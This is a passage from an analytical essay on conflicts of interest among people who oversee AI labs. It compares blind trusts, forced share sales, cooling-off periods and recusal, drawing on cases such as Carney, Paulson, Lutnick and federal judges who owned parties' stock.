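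Because the trust left this gap, Carney and the commissioner agreed to add a screen, in which officials keep certain business away from him so that he never has to step aside from it. The screen applies to government meetings, contracts and grants involving 103 companies, most of them connected to Brookfield. When officials find that a matter falls under the screen, they mark the papers so that nobody shows them to Carney, and another minister decides. The Government of Canada's *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2025) reports that by November 2025 officials had decided 13 cases and applied the screen in six. Of the other seven, five involved no direct interaction with the companies, and two were tax measures of general application.

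Critics object most to Carney being allowed to take part in decisions of general application unless the listed companies' interest in them is out of proportion to everyone else's. Duff Conacher of Democracy Watch told the committee that such decisions make up 99 percent of the total. The government's brief points out that he gave no evidence for the figure. Still, a housing or energy policy could raise Brookfield's share price without mentioning the company.

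Others object that the screen's two administrators are Carney's subordinates: his chief of staff and the Clerk of the Privy Council, the country's most senior civil servant. The usual defense is that these two handle everything bound for the prime minister's desk, so nobody else could run the screen as well. There is also a precedent. A chief of staff to Stephen Harper, an earlier prime minister, had a screen that the chief of staff's own deputy administered. Carney's administrators also consult the commissioner, who is independent of the government, but he told the committee that he gives advice and doesn't make the decisions for them.

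Gregory Levine, a lawyer who testified, thought relying on a screen suggests that the trust is ineffective. That seems right for the original assets, and it is consistent with US law, under which an original asset counts as a conflict until the trustee gives notice that it is gone. In Ontario, by contrast, eight ministers had trusts and none had a screen, because the province's integrity commissioner, Cathryn Motherwell, considers that the trust deals with the conflict.

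The committee published 20 recommendations in April 2026. It called for a law requiring every prime minister to sell all such assets within 60 days of taking office, and said that putting them in a blind trust "does not constitute true divestment." It also asked for public disclosure of the broad categories of assets in officials' trusts, a written log of screened matters, and non-partisan civil servants to run the screens. The committee members from Carney's Liberal Party dissented. Lévesque (2026), in *An ethics report just called on Mark Carney to sell his investments*, considers most of the proposals very unlikely to become law.

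The chair, the Conservative John Brassard, asked the government for a comprehensive response when he presented the report, according to the record on openparliament.ca. The government does not appear to have published one by the end of November 2026. Its position is still the one it gave a year earlier, that the trust and the screen let people enter government from business while protecting the integrity of decisions. In November 2026 Brassard was still calling on Carney to divest fully, Legree (2026) reported in *Q&A* after the government awarded a contract to the satellite company Telesat.

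### The case for blind trusts

The best argument for a blind trust is that it separates an overseer's inside knowledge from decisions about her shares. She learns things that investors would pay to know, for instance that a safety committee is about to stop a release. If she manages her own shares, she could sell before the news comes out, and even an innocent sale would look suspicious. A trustee who never hears from her cannot trade on what she knows. This protection works from the first day, even while she still knows exactly what is in the trust, but she loses it if she orders a sale, as Frist did.

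A trust also allows a gradual sale. If a director sells $2 million of shares in the week before a release, investors may take it as a warning about the model. They can infer much less from a trustee's sales, and the trustee can wait for a lock-up to end or for a reasonable price. This matters more for a founder with a very large holding than for our overseer, whose 20,000 shares could be sold in a large stock market with little effect on the price.

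It is much less clear whether blind trusts make decisions more impartial. No study seems to have compared the decisions of officials with and without blind trusts. Such a study would be hard to do, partly because few officials appear to use them. No count is readily available for the US executive branch. When the commissioners of Canada's two largest provinces testified, only eight ministers in Ontario and five in Quebec had blind trusts. One probable reason for the low numbers is that an official who is willing to let a trustee sell her shares can usually sell them herself, and in the United States she may be able to defer the tax on the gain.

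Both provincial commissioners told the Canadian committee that they had seen no evidence that trusts fail, and Motherwell wanted proof of failure before anyone made ministers sell. Their experience carries some weight because they approve and monitor the trusts. But a commissioner who can see whether a minister and a trustee kept to the rules still can't see whether the minister favored a company he remembered owning, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that trusts prevent bias.

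Another witness, identified in the committee's report as Stedman, said that the only way to ensure an official doesn't know her assets is for her to sell everything and put the cash in the trust. He did not think this suitable for every case, because having to sell could keep good people out of office. But it works well for the overseer with $2 million of freely tradable shares. The sale itself would end her conflict over the lab, and because the US rules accept cash, her trust would be blind from the first day. If her shares are locked up or unvested, she can't sell them first, so she would have to give them up or stay out of decisions about the lab until the trustee could sell.

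## What does selling the shares remove, and what does it leave?

Once the overseer has sold her $2 million of lab shares, she no longer loses money on them by voting for a delay. Unlike with a blind trust, she doesn't have to forget what she owns or wait for a trustee to sell it, and others can check the record of the sale. Selling therefore removes the conflict created by the shares more fully than a blind trust can. But it leaves her other ties to the lab in place, and it may be expensive for her.

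A US agency can force a sale by banning a type of holding for everyone in certain posts, or by ordering one employee to sell a holding that interferes with her work. She normally has no more than 90 days to comply with such an order. A congressional committee can also make a sale a condition of confirming a nominee. No agency has this general power over a private lab's directors or an outside evaluator, so their own organization would have to write the requirement into their contracts.

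### The tax on a forced sale

If the overseer's shares cost her $200,000 and she sells them for $2 million, she has a taxable gain of $1.8 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent (20 percent capital gains tax plus 3.8 percent on investment income), she owes $428,400. If she had kept the shares, she would owe nothing yet.

Section 1043 of the tax code, *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, lets federal officials defer this tax. Before selling, the official asks the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which confirms that she has to sell because of a conflict. Within 60 days of the sale, she puts the proceeds into "permitted property," meaning US government securities or diversified funds. The gain carries over to the new investment. If the overseer puts the whole $2 million into a fund, she pays no tax now, but for tax purposes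 the fund cost her only $200,000. If she later sells it for $2.2 million, she owes tax on a gain of $2 million. If she reinvests only $1.5 million and keeps the rest in cash, she immediately owes $119,000 in tax on the $500,000 she kept.

If the fund grows by 6 percent a year and she sells after ten years, deferring the tax leaves her about $258,000 better off after tax than paying it at the start. If she still holds the fund when she dies, her heirs generally owe no tax on the deferred gain.

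Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official cannot get the certificate for property already sold, so someone who conscientiously sells early loses the tax deferral. The certificate also covers only capital gains. In one example in the regulations, a Commerce Department employee has to sell shares acquired through stock options. His gain counts as ordinary income, like wages, so he cannot defer the tax on it. Many people who leave AI labs for government will have at least some equity of this kind.

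Officials may keep small holdings. In an example on FindLaw, an employee who owns $25,000 of stock in one public company may keep $15,000 under an exemption and request a certificate of divestiture for the other $10,000, or request one for all $25,000.

Executive branch employees, federal judges, and their spouses and minor or dependent children can use section 1043. "Special" government employees, who are mostly experts serving a limited number of days a year, cannot. Advisory committee members usually serve on this basis. In *Individuals Eligible for Certificates of Divestiture* (1995), the Office of Government Ethics also ruled out state employees and other relatives who live with a federal employee. Private directors and evaluators cannot use it either, so a lab director who sold the same shares would owe the $428,400 for the year of the sale. The lab could reimburse her, but it would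 then be making a large payment to its own overseer.

Representative Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to end the tax deferral for executive branch staff (U.S. Congress, 2010), but it failed. The deferral postpones tax for rich appointees, but it probably also makes conflicts rarer, because without it officials would have more reason to ask for a waiver instead of selling.

### A ban on the whole class of holdings

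Ordering people to sell case by case depends on somebody noticing each conflict. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted a broader rule in February 2022. Two of its regional presidents, Robert Kaplan of Dallas and Eric Rosengren of Boston, had traded for their own accounts in 2020 while the central bank was rescuing financial markets. Both retired soon after the trades became public, and Rosengren cited his health.

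Under the 2022 rules, senior officials may not buy individual stocks or sector funds, and may not hold individual bonds or cryptocurrencies. They must give 45 days' notice of a trade and keep what they buy for at least a year. Officials already in office had 12 months to get rid of anything the rules did not permit. They may still own diversified funds, so they can benefit from economic growth without depending much on one company. An equivalent rule for AI overseers would cover the labs, their chip suppliers and their main investors.

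There is little evidence of what the rules have achieved, and nobody seems to have published a study of whether they changed interest-rate decisions. Such a study would be hard to do because the rate-setting committee usually votes unanimously or nearly unanimously. The scandal was also mainly about the timing of trades, and the Fed's inspector general later found that Kaplan and Rosengren had broken no law, though their trading could create an appearance of conflict. Compliance has been imperfect. In October 2022 Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta reserve bank, disclosed that outside managers had traded for him at times when officials may not trade.

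### Henry Paulson and Goldman Sachs

Henry Paulson ran the investment bank Goldman Sachs before he became US Treasury secretary in 2006. The New York Times article *Paulson’s Calls to Goldman Tested Ethics* (2009) reports that he sold all his Goldman holdings and went further than his predecessors by promising to avoid any substantive interaction with the bank's executives unless he first obtained a waiver. The promise was meant to address his relationships with former colleagues, which selling the shares did not remove.

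The promise lasted until the financial crisis. On September 16, 2008, the government announced that it would rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan. AIG owed money to Goldman, which received about $13 billion because of the rescue, according to City AM's *Paulson faces ethics spat over Goldman*. Paulson obtained two waivers on the afternoon of September 17, one from the White House counsel's office and one from the Treasury. His calendars, which Capitalmind (2009) quotes from the Times, show 26 conversations with his successor at Goldman, Lloyd Blankfein, before the waivers. Two of his calls to Blankfein came on the morning and at midday of September 17, a few hours before he obtained the waivers.

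Paulson told Congress that stepping aside would have been wrong. His spokeswoman said in SHINE's *Paulson caught in controversy over conversations with Goldman CEO* that Lehman Brothers had just failed and officials feared the panic would spread to the last two large investment banks, Morgan Stanley and Goldman. A Treasury secretary who could not speak to one of them would have been badly hampered. She also denied that he had helped Goldman more than its rivals.

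The call records are only suggestive. In the week of the AIG rescue, Paulson spoke to Blankfein two dozen times and to the head of Morgan Stanley 12 times, according to The Daily Beast's *Paulson's Phone Calls to Goldman*. Both banks were in danger, so the comparison is fair. But nobody outside the calls knows what the men discussed, and some of the earlier calls may not have been "substantive." City Ethics, a site on local government ethics, offers the fairly innocent explanation that Paulson talked most to the person he respected most or felt most comfortable with. That is still a kind of bias if the person an official trusts most runs one of the banks asking for help.

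Stearns, who questioned Paulson at a hearing in 2009, argued that Paulson's reputation gave him a stake in Goldman's success even though he had no money in it. Selling shares cannot remove that stake. But the sale did remove a financial conflict that would have been clear without counting his phone calls. If Paulson had kept his holding, worth roughly $500 million, a 10 percent move in Goldman's share price during the rescue would have changed his wealth by $50 million.

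His promise also failed in a way that AI overseers could repeat. It stayed in force while little depended on it, but the government lifted it when the decisions became urgent and he seemed indispensable. An AI official who used to work at a lab might likewise stay out of that lab's routine business, then receive a waiver when one of its models causes an emergency.

### Howard Lutnick and the family firm

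Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, led the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald until he joined the cabinet in February 2025. His department writes the export rules for advanced AI chips and contains CAISI. Lutnick promised to give up his stake in Cantor within 90 days of his confirmation, and he announced the transactions on the last day, May 19. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Divests Cantor Fitzgerald to His Children, 26North* (2025) reported that ownership of Cantor would go to trusts for his children, with a minority investment from an outside group. These were ordinary family trusts, not blind ones, and his son Brandon, who had become Cantor's chairman, controlled the trusts that bought the voting shares. Lutnick also sold $361 million of stock in related companies, according to InvestmentNews' *Commerce chief Howard Lutnick divesting ownership in Cantor Fitzgerald* (2025).

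The Cantor sale closed on October 6, 20 weeks after the deadline. In the meantime, the White House gave Lutnick a limited waiver, dated July 8. According to NOTUS's *The White House Has Given Howard Lutnick a ‘Limited’ Waiver*, the waiver let him take part in general government business that could directly affect Cantor and the related companies. The White House counsel wrote that the interest was "not so substantial as to be likely to affect the integrity" of his service.

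In December 2025 the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Dean (2025) asked the department's inspector general to find out why the sale took so long and what Lutnick had worked on under the waiver. The delay is probably the weaker part of their complaint. Lutnick's ethics agreement allowed for regulatory approvals, and Cantor Fitzgerald announced that he had given up all economic benefits from the companies as of May 16. If that is true, a rise in Cantor's profits that summer would not have made him richer.

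Who buys the shares is a harder problem. The criminal conflict-of-interest law counts a minor child's holdings as the official's own, but not an adult child's, so Lutnick could end the legal conflict by passing the business to his grown sons. Most parents still care whether their children prosper after they grow up. A broader ethics rule still forbids him to use his office for the private gain of relatives, but applying it requires judging what he used his office for, which is much harder to establish than ownership.

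The chip rules are one example. China Money Network's *China Chip Loophole Puts Howard Lutnick and Cantor Ties under Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a New York Times review of companies that rent out Nvidia's AI chips in Southeast Asia, often to Chinese customers who are not allowed to buy them directly. One of these companies, Bitdeer, is building a data center in Malaysia. It is a client of Cantor, which acted as sales agent this year for a Bitdeer share offering of up to $1 billion. Lutnick has favored a milder version of the planned controls on such centers. It would cover seven countries and only future shipments, and companies would have to notify the government of some Chinese use but would not automatically need a license.

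The Times found no evidence that Cantor's investments influenced Lutnick, and the data center clients are a small part of its business. He may simply think that strict controls would hurt American companies, as other officials do. His department says he follows his ethics agreement and doesn't discuss its work with his sons. But Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule* (2026) carried a headline with the words "to benefit family business." That headline goes well beyond what the Times found, and it would have been much harder to write if Lutnick had sold everything to strangers.

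Three House Democrats then asked Cantor for records of its dealings in Nvidia stock. The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026) reports that Cantor called their claims inaccurate and said its Nvidia holdings fell because clients closed their positions. Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported that by early December, Lutnick also faced questions in the Senate about chip sales to China. Whatever the outcome of these inquiries, a sale that complied with the ethics agreement has not given outsiders much reason to trust the decisions.

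### What the seller may still want

Even a sale to strangers leaves the overseer with some interest in the price. If the lab's shares triple after she sells, she has missed out on $4 million. She might then prefer decisions that hold the price down, because they make her sale look less foolish. This matters in practice for officials such as Collin Burns, who sold Anthropic shares, though there seems to be no research on whether such regret affects anyone's judgment. An overseer who plans to buy back in when she leaves office has a clearer motive, since a delay that cuts the price by 10 percent would let her buy the same shares for $200,000 less.

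Her new investments can also include shares in the lab. Suppose she puts the $2 million in a diversified fund that has 2 percent of its money in the lab. A 10 percent fall in the lab's shares then costs her $4,000. A loss that small can be ignored in most cases, which is why rules usually permit such funds.

A future job at the lab would be worth much more to her than the shares she sold. If the lab would pay her $1 million a year after she leaves her post, and she could earn $300,000 elsewhere, five years there would be worth an extra $3.5 million. Federal law treats a prospective employer's interests as hers once she begins negotiating, but it does not cover a job she only hopes for. That hope is realistic in AI, where the labs employ much of the available talent and one of Anthropic's trustees has since joined the company.

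### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

Some of the best evidence on future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) compared how patent examiners treated firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. The examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. The underlying paper, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, adds that the extra patents were broader in scope and of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

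Tabakovic and Wollmann, writing for the Cato Institute, found that examiners extended much of their leniency to firms that never hired them but were near the one that did. People often choose jobs by location, so an examiner hoping to work in a certain city would have reason to please several firms there. An examiner may innocently admire a firm's work, approve more of it for that reason, and later want to join, but admiration for one firm does not explain leniency toward its neighbors. The leniency was also greatest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions, as one would expect if the examiners had jobs in mind.

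The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, also has a busy revolving door. Chicago Booth cites a count by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, in which former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015), which followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases on misleading accounts, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases. This is probably because law firms want to hire formidable litigators, and lawyers can show that they are formidable by winning. The paper did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

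These results can both be right, because the two jobs reward different behavior. An SEC trial lawyer works in public against a skilled opponent, so going easy would make her look weak. A patent examiner handles applications that few others read, so an extra approval does her little harm and pleases the firm that filed it. Most AI oversight looks more like the examiner's job. A safety committee deliberates in private, and an evaluator may send her report only to the lab. If she published her tests, she could show other employers, and perhaps even the lab, that she is good at finding dangerous flaws.

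### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars a person from working for those she oversaw until some time after she leaves. Most US officials face a weaker rule. They may join a company they regulated as soon as they leave office, but they may never represent it before the government on a specific case they handled themselves. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for one year, or two years for the most senior. Senior bank examiners, however, must wait a year before working for a bank they were responsible for. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets a similar rule for auditors. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year, the audit firm may not audit that client.

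For the overseer with $3.5 million to gain from five years at the lab, a one-year ban removes only the first year's $700,000 and leaves $2.8 million. A two-year ban leaves $2.1 million. A ban is more effective if the lab loses interest in her while she waits. That may well happen in AI, because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, but contacts stay useful for longer. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The connection had kept its value for as long as the senator stayed, so a year's wait would not necessarily have made it worthless.

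There is little direct evidence on whether cooling-off periods make officials more impartial while they are still in office. The patent findings suggest that they should, since examiners were less lenient when jobs were scarce. The SEC findings suggest a drawback, because a ban could also weaken a lawyer's incentive to show her skill. A ban limited to the overseen labs would avoid most of this problem, because overseers could still work for a university, a testing organization or a law firm.

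### Does a forced sale keep experts away?

The usual objection to compulsory sales is that capable people will refuse the job. The government defers capital gains tax on these sales partly for this reason, and the regulations on certificates of divestiture list attracting and retaining highly qualified staff as a purpose of the deferral. The objection is stronger for AI than for most fields. A researcher who leaves a lab may own little except its shares and expect them to rise a great deal. If the shares would have tripled, selling $2 million of them costs her $4 million in gains, or about 20 years of a senior federal salary. She also forfeits any unvested equity, which a certificate does not cover.

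Data on recruitment are poor because people who decline such posts rarely appear in any record. Paulson and Lutnick both accepted, but they were already very rich and the posts were in the cabinet. The Federal Reserve has kept filling its senior positions since 2022, including with Beth Hammack, a former Goldman Sachs partner who became president of the Cleveland reserve bank in 2024. This is slight evidence that strict rules still leave willing candidates. In Pham-Kanter's FDA data, only 13 percent of participants on average had an interest in the company seeking approval, so medicine, at least, has many experts without one. Fewer people understand the most advanced AI models, and a larger share of them have worked for the labs.

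An agency could pay more, hire from universities, or give people time to sell at a decent price. But it could not safely compensate them for the growth they miss. If it promised the overseer whatever her shares would have earned, a delay that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost her $200,000, just as it would have when she owned the shares.

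## Does stepping aside from decisions work?

An overseer who can't or won't sell her shares may be able to keep them and stay out of the decisions that affect them. She avoids the tax on a sale and keeps any growth in the shares. But her stake is no smaller, so the result depends on whether she actually stays out of those decisions and on who makes them instead.

### When an official must step aside

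The criminal conflict-of-interest statute applies to a particular matter that will have a "direct and predictable" effect on an official's finances. Under the federal ethics regulations, an effect is direct if a close causal link connects the decision to the gain or loss, even if the money comes later. It is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen, regardless of the amount. Effects that depend on speculative events, or that reach the official only through the general economy, do not count. A government report that finds a lab's new model dangerous would normally qualify because it could delay the release, but a grant for basic research that might lower every lab's costs in ten years probably would not.

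Under the regulations, safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter because they affect one identifiable industry, while a change in how the tax authority calculates depreciation is not, because it affects businesses of every kind. AI decisions can be sorted the same way. The limits below, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, show how much stock an official may own and still take part.

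| Decision | Kind of matter | Most she may own and still take part |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's test report on her lab's model | Specific parties, including her lab | $15,000 |
| A test report on a rival's model that would also affect her lab | Specific parties, not including her lab | $25,000 |
| A testing rule for all developers of advanced models | One industry | $25,000 in any one affected company, $50,000 in all of them |
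| A plan to bring AI into schools, hospitals and offices | Broad policy | No limit |

The first limit was $5,000 until the Office of Government Ethics raised it in 2002. An official may also hold up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on the affected sector, and any amount in diversified funds. The limits for shares cover only publicly traded ones, so a stake of any size in an unlisted lab counts.

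Our overseer, with $2 million in one lab, would have to stay out of everything in the first three rows, which is most of what an AI safety official does. She could still work on the broad plan, and if it raised the lab's share price by 10 percent, she would gain $200,000 without breaking the statute. Many real documents would be harder to classify. For example, a national AI strategy might combine goals for the whole economy with a chapter on the few companies that train the largest models, and she might have to skip that chapter while helping to write the rest.

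Prosecutors rarely use the statute. TRAC, a project that collects federal enforcement records, lists two prosecutions under it in fiscal year 2026. The low number could mean either that officials obey the statute or that violations are hard to find.

### Judges who owned shares in the companies before them

The rule for federal judges is much stricter. A judge must step aside if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in a party. The U.S. Code defines a financial interest as ownership "however small," though shares held through a mutual fund don't count unless the judge helps manage the fund. Diaz and Alagna (2023), in *The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act*, give the example of a judge whose ten-year-old received $50 of stock as a birthday present. The judge doesn't have to report the stock, but she can't hear a case involving that company. Judges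 must also make a reasonable effort to keep track of what their families own.

This rule requires almost no judgment, so compliance is fairly easy to check. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal compared the financial disclosures of about 700 federal judges for 2010 to 2018 with court dockets. The newspaper found that 131 judges had heard a total of 685 such cases, according to the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases...*. One of them, Rodney Gilstrap of Texas, heard 138 of the cases.

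About two-thirds of the rulings on contested motions favored the judge's financial interest, according to The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves...*. (The ABA Journal gives the figure as two-thirds of the judges, not of the rulings.) This proves little without a comparison, because large companies have good lawyers and may win two-thirds of such motions even before judges who own no shares.

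Some of the judges blamed their failure to recuse on clerks, or on misspelled company names that the conflict-checking software had missed. Others wrongly thought they could hear a case if a money manager ran the account or if their own role was minor. Julia Smith Gibbons, an appeals judge, wrote an opinion favoring Ford after her husband's adviser had bought Ford stock for his retirement account. She said she had misunderstood the rule. Most of this looks like carelessness, although CREW's *Justice Roberts gets it wrong* reports that 61 judges actively traded a party's shares during the case.

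Chief Justice John Roberts replied in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* that the 685 cases were less than 0.03% of the 2.5 million civil cases filed in those years, "a 99.97% compliance rate." He added that 83 of the 131 judges had only one or two lapses, and that the Journal had not reported that any conflict affected how a judge handled a case.

The 99.97 percent figure is the wrong measure of compliance, because most of the 2.5 million cases involved no company in which the judge owned stock. The right measure is how often judges stepped aside when they had a conflict, but nobody seems to have published that figure. The data do show that 131 of about 700 judges, or 19 percent, broke a simple rule at least once in nine years.

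The courts had also been warned. They introduced the screening software after a Washington Post investigation in 2006, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges' financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. In 2014 the nonprofit newsroom Center for Public Integrity found 24 appeals cases in which judges owned stock in a company appearing before them. Roberts himself once missed a conflict because he had listed a holding by its stock symbol, according to the judicial reform group Fix the Court (2021). The group added that some Supreme Court justices check for conflicts with software, while others rely on a clerk with a sheet of paper.

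### The 2022 disclosure law

Before 2022, anyone who wanted to see a judge's financial report had to ask the courts' administrative office, which then told the judge who was asking. A lawyer with a case before that judge therefore had a reason not to ask. The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act became law in May 2022 and replaced this procedure with a searchable online database, which opened that November. Judges must also report securities trades above $1,000 within 30 days of learning of the trade or 45 days of the trade itself, whichever comes first. The fee for a late report is $200.

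When the House debated the final bill in April 2022, Representative Hakeem Jeffries said that the count of improper cases had passed 1,000 and that judges had notified the parties in 836 of them that their cases could be reopened (Congressional Record, *Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act*, 2022). Darrell Issa, a Republican who championed the bill, told the House that it was "likely not to lead to a lot more recusals." He expected it to help mainly by giving lawyers information they could use. No follow-up count seems to show whether violations have fallen.

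### An experiment on judges and lawyers

Issa's argument assumes that lawyers who learn of a conflict will act on it. Dane Thorley's *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments* (2019) reports a field experiment that tested something close to this. It studied elected judges in Wisconsin and in Harris County, Texas, who were hearing civil cases argued by lawyers who had given at least $200 to their campaigns.

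In Wisconsin, the experiment covered 60 cases. Thorley and his colleagues randomly chose 28 in which the judge would receive a letter from a group at Fordham University. The letter named the donor and the amount donated, and asked the judge to step aside. The judges in the other 32 cases got no letter. The researchers then checked court records to see whether the judge withdrew or disclosed the donation, and whether the opposing lawyer asked for a new judge.

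| Wisconsin cases | Letter (28) | No letter (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge stepped aside | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Judge disclosed the donation | 32% | 0% |
| A lawyer asked the judge to step aside | 0 cases | 0 cases |

(The percentages are weighted, because some cases had a higher chance of being chosen for a letter.)

The letter made judges much more likely to disclose the donation but had no detectable effect on whether they stepped aside. In the eight cases where the judge disclosed the donation, no opposing lawyer asked for a different judge. Thorley also tracked 210 similar cases outside the experiment. Judges stepped aside in 12 of them and disclosed the donation in none.

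Eight cases is a very small sample. Even if lawyers normally objected 30 percent of the time, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing no objection in eight cases. The Texas half of the study adds little, because judges there told the court administration about the letters and the researchers stopped sending them. The conflict was also mild. The average donation was about $330, and under Wisconsin's rules a lawful contribution does not by itself require a judge to step aside. A lawyer who learned that the judge owned $2 million of the other side's stock would have a much stronger argument for recusal.

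Thorley's explanation is still persuasive. A lawyer's recusal request usually goes first to the judge whose impartiality is in doubt. If it fails, the lawyer has annoyed someone who will probably rule on future clients' cases. To step aside, the judge has to admit the conflict and hand the work to a colleague, who may think she is shirking.

AI oversight may be worse in this respect. A court case at least has an opposing party who loses if the judge is biased. When a safety committee meets in private to discuss a release, the people a bad decision would harm have no lawyer present. Staff who know about a member's shares may depend on her for promotion, and an outside evaluator may depend on her for access to the next model.

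### Taking the decision away from the conflicted person

The usual remedy is to have someone else decide whether a judge must step aside. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends sending disputed requests to an independent judge and requiring written reasons. This helps only if the independent judge is willing to rule against a colleague. Thorley doubts that other elected judges would be, since they take donations too and dislike such requests just as much. Fix the Court (2025) accuses federal judges of covering for colleagues who hear cases involving universities where those colleagues are paid to teach. Discretion also produces uneven results. Buhai (2011) examined appeals from 1980 to 2007 against judges' refusals to step aside and found substantial differences between regions of the country.

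Another remedy is to publish a list of recusals. RAND's *Fixing Judicial Recusals* (2016) argues for disclosing every recusal prompted by a judge's stock ownership, so that researchers can measure the effects. New York passed a law in December 2020 requiring judges to explain their recusals, and joined Alaska and Wisconsin in keeping such records, according to Fix the Court. But in Thorley's Wisconsin cases, few of the judges who withdrew gave the specific reason, even though court officials had told the researchers that the paperwork would include it.

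Conflict-of-interest checks work better when they are automatic and an outsider runs them. One proposal in the ABA Journal's *To recuse or not?* would make lawyers certify, at the start of every case, that they have compared the parties with the judge's latest disclosures. Because every lawyer would have to do it, no judge could take it as an insult. A safety committee could similarly have an outside ethics officer compare each member's holdings with the agenda before every meeting.

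The newspaper investigations are decent evidence that this kind of matching finds conflicts, since reporters with two public lists caught hundreds of cases that the courts' own checks had missed. Thorley's letters suggest that finding conflicts is not enough, because an outsider with no authority got some judges to disclose a donation but not to step aside. The ethics officer would therefore need the power to remove a member from an agenda item.

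Outsiders can exploit automatic removal by creating a conflict on purpose. In Utah a judge must step aside if a lawyer in the case has donated more than $50. Thorley heard in informal interviews that lawyers at least consider making small donations to judges they want to avoid. A lab could try the same with a strict evaluator by offering her a small consulting contract. Overseers would need to refuse all such payments, and an unsolicited gift that they return should not disqualify them.

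### Conflicts that the rule does not reach

Even if everyone complied, the rule would not cover every conflict of interest. A judge who owns shares in General Motors is allowed to hear a case against Ford because she owns no part of Ford. But a ruling that makes carmakers easier to sue could hurt both companies.

In *Stock Ownership of Federal Judges and its Impact on Corporations*, Knill, Kindelsperger and Ovtchinnikov (2021) found that judges who owned stock in other companies in a litigant's industry were more likely to rule in that litigant's favor. Courts assign district judges to cases at random, so companies could not steer weak cases toward friendly judges. But stock ownership is not random, and a judge who thinks well of an industry may buy its stock and also find its lawyers convincing. Knill and colleagues tried to address this by separating out large investments, among other tests,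 and their results held. Their study is better evidence than the two-thirds figure from the Journal's investigation because it includes a comparison with other judges.

The same thing could easily happen in AI. If our overseer steps aside from decisions about her own lab but votes to delay a rival's model, her lab may gain customers and her shares may rise. If she votes for a lenient standard in the rival's case, her lab can ask for the same treatment later. The federal rule for officials covers the first example if the effect is direct and predictable. A private committee would have to write its own rule, and the simplest would also remove her from any decision about a competitor. Recusal is hard to use for broad policy, because an official who avoided every policy that might affect AI companies would have little left to do.

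### Influence before the vote

An overseer can also shape a decision before she steps aside from it. Suppose a committee chair owns shares in a lab. In January, the committee sets a test for a dangerous capability. Her colleagues want to call a model unsafe if it completes 10 percent of a set of harmful tasks, but she persuades them to raise the threshold to 20 percent. In June, the lab's new model scores 15 percent. She steps aside from the vote and the minutes record that she took no part, but the others approve the release under the threshold she chose.

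For federal officials, advice and investigation count as taking part, so the statute can cover early work on a specific model. It is less clear that the statute covers a testing method written before anyone knows which models it will apply to. The rule for judges applies from the pretrial stage onward, and several judges the Journal contacted wrongly thought that routine steps such as transferring a case did not count. A committee could follow the courts by recording the date each member's recusal begins and having someone else set the agenda from then on. It could also reopen any standard that a conflicted member helped write. There seems to be no research on whether such measures work.

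When an overseer recuses herself, the people who take over may be her subordinates. They know what she owns, so they can guess which answer would please her without being told, and they have a reason to give it because she decides their promotions. The bargaining experiments suggest that this pressure could be real, since even agents on a flat fee leaned toward their client.

An outside screener can divert papers before they reach a recused official, but the deputy who decides in her place must also be protected from retaliation by her. The deputy could report to another senior official on that matter, and that official would also write the part of the deputy's performance review that covers it. Canada's screen for Mark Carney passes decisions to another minister, but this offers only limited protection because a prime minister chooses the ministers.

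### Losing the member who knows most

The person with the conflict may also be the one who best understands the model, because she acquired both her shares and her knowledge by working at the lab. Recusing her can therefore make the decision less accurate. Suppose three people vote on whether a model is safe. Two of them judge correctly 60 percent of the time and the third, an expert, 80 percent. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. Replacing the expert with another member who is right 60 percent of the time lowers this to about 65 percent.

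But if the expert's shares bias her so much that she is right only half the time, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, and the replacement is an improvement. In this example, removing her helps only if the bias makes her a worse judge than her replacement. (It would help sooner if the others defer to her, because then her errors would spread to their votes.)

A committee can try to keep a recused member's knowledge without her vote. She could give every member written answers to factual questions, then leave before the discussion. A private committee can do this freely, but a federal official would usually need a waiver, because giving advice counts as taking part. In the FDA recounts, removing the conflicted members' votes changed no results, which is mildly reassuring about the effect of losing votes. But the recounts can't show what the committees would have decided if those members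 had never spoken.

Recusal can also change the result of a vote. When one of the nine Supreme Court justices steps aside, the court can split 4–4, which leaves the lower court's ruling in place. Fix the Court considers this a waste of everyone's time and wants justices to sell their individual stocks. On a safety committee, the consequences could be more serious. Suppose a committee has four members and needs three votes to halt a release. If one member steps aside, the other three must all agree to halt it, so her absence has the same effect as a vote for release. The committee can avoid this by requiring only a majority of those who vote, or by making delay the default until enough members approve.

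### When too few members are left

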